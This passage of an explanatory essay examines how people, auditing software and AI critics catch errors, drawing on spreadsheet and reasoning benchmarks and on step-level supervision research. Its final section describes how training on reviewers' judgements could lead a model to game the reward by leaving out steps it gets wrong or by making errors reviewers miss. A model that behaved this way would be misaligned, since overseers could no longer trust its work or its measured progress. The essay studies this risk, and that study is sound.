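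Professionals may also be tempted to make the mistake that Mukhtar and colleagues observed. In *Auditing spreadsheets*, Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues (2016) showed eight auditors at a large accounting firm a program that colours worksheets by risk. One said that a green sheet "will be correct", although this was a reaction to a demonstration and not a measurement.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad suggestions. Panko cites an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than those without one, because they often accepted incorrect advice. With auditing software, it is sensible for people to read the work before running the program, so that its highlights don't determine where they stop checking. None of these experiments compared this order with the reverse.

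### AI critics

Unlike rule-based auditing software, a language model can read the original task. In principle, it could notice that the bid pays one worker when the task asks for two. This makes AI critics, models that look for errors in work by people or other models, the most promising form of machine help, but tests from 2025 and 2026 show large gaps.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* includes 100 debugging tasks. Finance experts planted errors such as double counting and wrong references in workbooks with an average of 21 worksheets, and the models had to find and repair them without being told what or where they were. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected half of the cells that needed to change but fully repaired only 12 of the 100 workbooks. It did much better at building financial models. This resembles the pattern in people, but the two sets of tasks differ, so it doesn't prove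 that repairing is harder than building.

The 12% understates how many errors the model detected. A workbook counted as repaired only if every cell in it was right, and the average task required changes to 657 cells, many of which would have depended on a few faulty formulas. Across the whole benchmark, models failed mainly because they inspected too little of the workbook and chose the wrong cells to change. Newer models probably do better.

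Critics of written reasoning usually have to find the first wrong step. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) tested this on solutions to visual puzzles. SkyWork-R1V3-38B, a fairly small model, had the highest listed score, 62.3%. GPT-5 scored 52.6%, although it was the best at solving the puzzles. Skill at a task is therefore partly separate from skill at checking it, as Galletta also found for people who knew spreadsheets well.

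Long records make steps harder to judge. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the individual steps of AI agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the records, accuracy in judging steps fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. Accuracy fell relatively little for a version of Gemini that reasoned before answering. The losses on long records are a reason to give critics work in smaller sections, as in code inspection, although each section then needs enough context to make sense.

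A critic may also blame the wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that a mistake can look plausible where it occurs and become suspicious only when later steps use it. In the faulty wall bid, 24 hours of work looks fine, but a labour cost of $288 for a three-day job might not. A critic that checks one step at a time could accept the hours and reject the labour cost, even though the labour cost was calculated correctly. A person who knows this can trace the figure back to its source, but someone who corrects only the marked step may hide the original error.

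The most important limit on machine help is that models, like people, find omissions the hardest errors to catch. *Critical or Compliant?* tested six models on the flawed reasoning that its human participants had seen, which contained contradictions, invented details or omissions. All six had the most trouble with omissions. They ranged from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small open models, so the problem isn't confined to weak systems, though a different prompt might have changed the results. If the model and the person both overlook what is missing, using both reduces errors in the written steps but does little about omissions.

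A list of what the work must contain can make omissions easier to catch. In the benchmark by Garre and colleagues, professionals have written criteria for each task, such as naming all eight codes for housebound patients, so an AI judge doesn't have to work out what a complete answer must include. The judge can also open the workbook to check the answer against those criteria. A person who asks an AI system for a wall bid could do the same on a small scale by writing down, before seeing the result, that the bid must include two workers, fringe benefits, materials and markup.

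### Training on reviewers' judgements

When reviewers miss an error in process supervision, the training rewards the faulty step and makes similar steps more likely in the model's later work.

The best-known early results are encouraging. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition maths problems. They used these to train a model that scores solutions, and compared it with one trained only on whether final answers were right. Each model then picked the solution it scored highest from 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, and the other for 72.4%. Picking the most common answer, without a scoring model, was correct for 69.6%.

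The human judgements must have contained some mistakes, but they were still more useful than final answers alone. Their advantage also grew as the scoring models had more solutions to choose from, even though a larger set could include more wrong solutions that looked good. But the experiment used the scores only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so it can't show whether a model would learn to make the errors that reviewers miss. The comparison is also less exact because the two scoring models learned from different sets of solutions.

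Training a model on the errors reviewers find could leave it with a larger share of errors that are hard to detect. Suppose a model makes 50 easy errors, of which reviewers detect 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which they detect 30%. Reviewers find 60 errors in total. If training eliminates exactly those 60, 5 easy errors and 35 hard ones remain, and equally skilled reviewers will find only 15 of those 40, or 38%. Reported errors will have fallen by 75%, from 60 to 15, but actual errors by only 60%, from 100 to 40, so anyone who judges the model by reported errors will overestimate its improvement.

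The outcome is worse if the model replaces errors that are easy to find with ones that are hard to find. A missing step can't be marked down, so a model could raise its score by leaving out the parts it often gets wrong. To prevent this, the reward would have to include a check for completeness.

Recent evidence partly supports the concern. If omissions are the hardest errors for AI critics too, replacing human judgements with a model's won't solve the problem of missed omissions. Blaming a later step instead of the original mistake would also distort training, since it would penalise correct arithmetic and reward the wrong assumption behind it. Results on long agent records suggest that judgements are least reliable for the long tasks that are hardest for people to supervise.

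Many training tasks, however, have known answers. Comparing a wall bid of $998.40 with the right answer of $1,372.80 exposes the error, even if every step looks fine. That comparison misses the swapped $480, but a careful reviewer of the steps can catch it. Using both checks therefore removes much of the risk in mathematics, and in programming where good tests exist. It helps less with forecasts, business plans and research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

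All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on complete judgements and one on judgements that overlook omissions, and count the omissions in new work from each. None of the studies above did this. In the meantime, before training a model on reviewers' judgements, developers could plant known errors among the solutions they send to the reviewers to see which types they miss.
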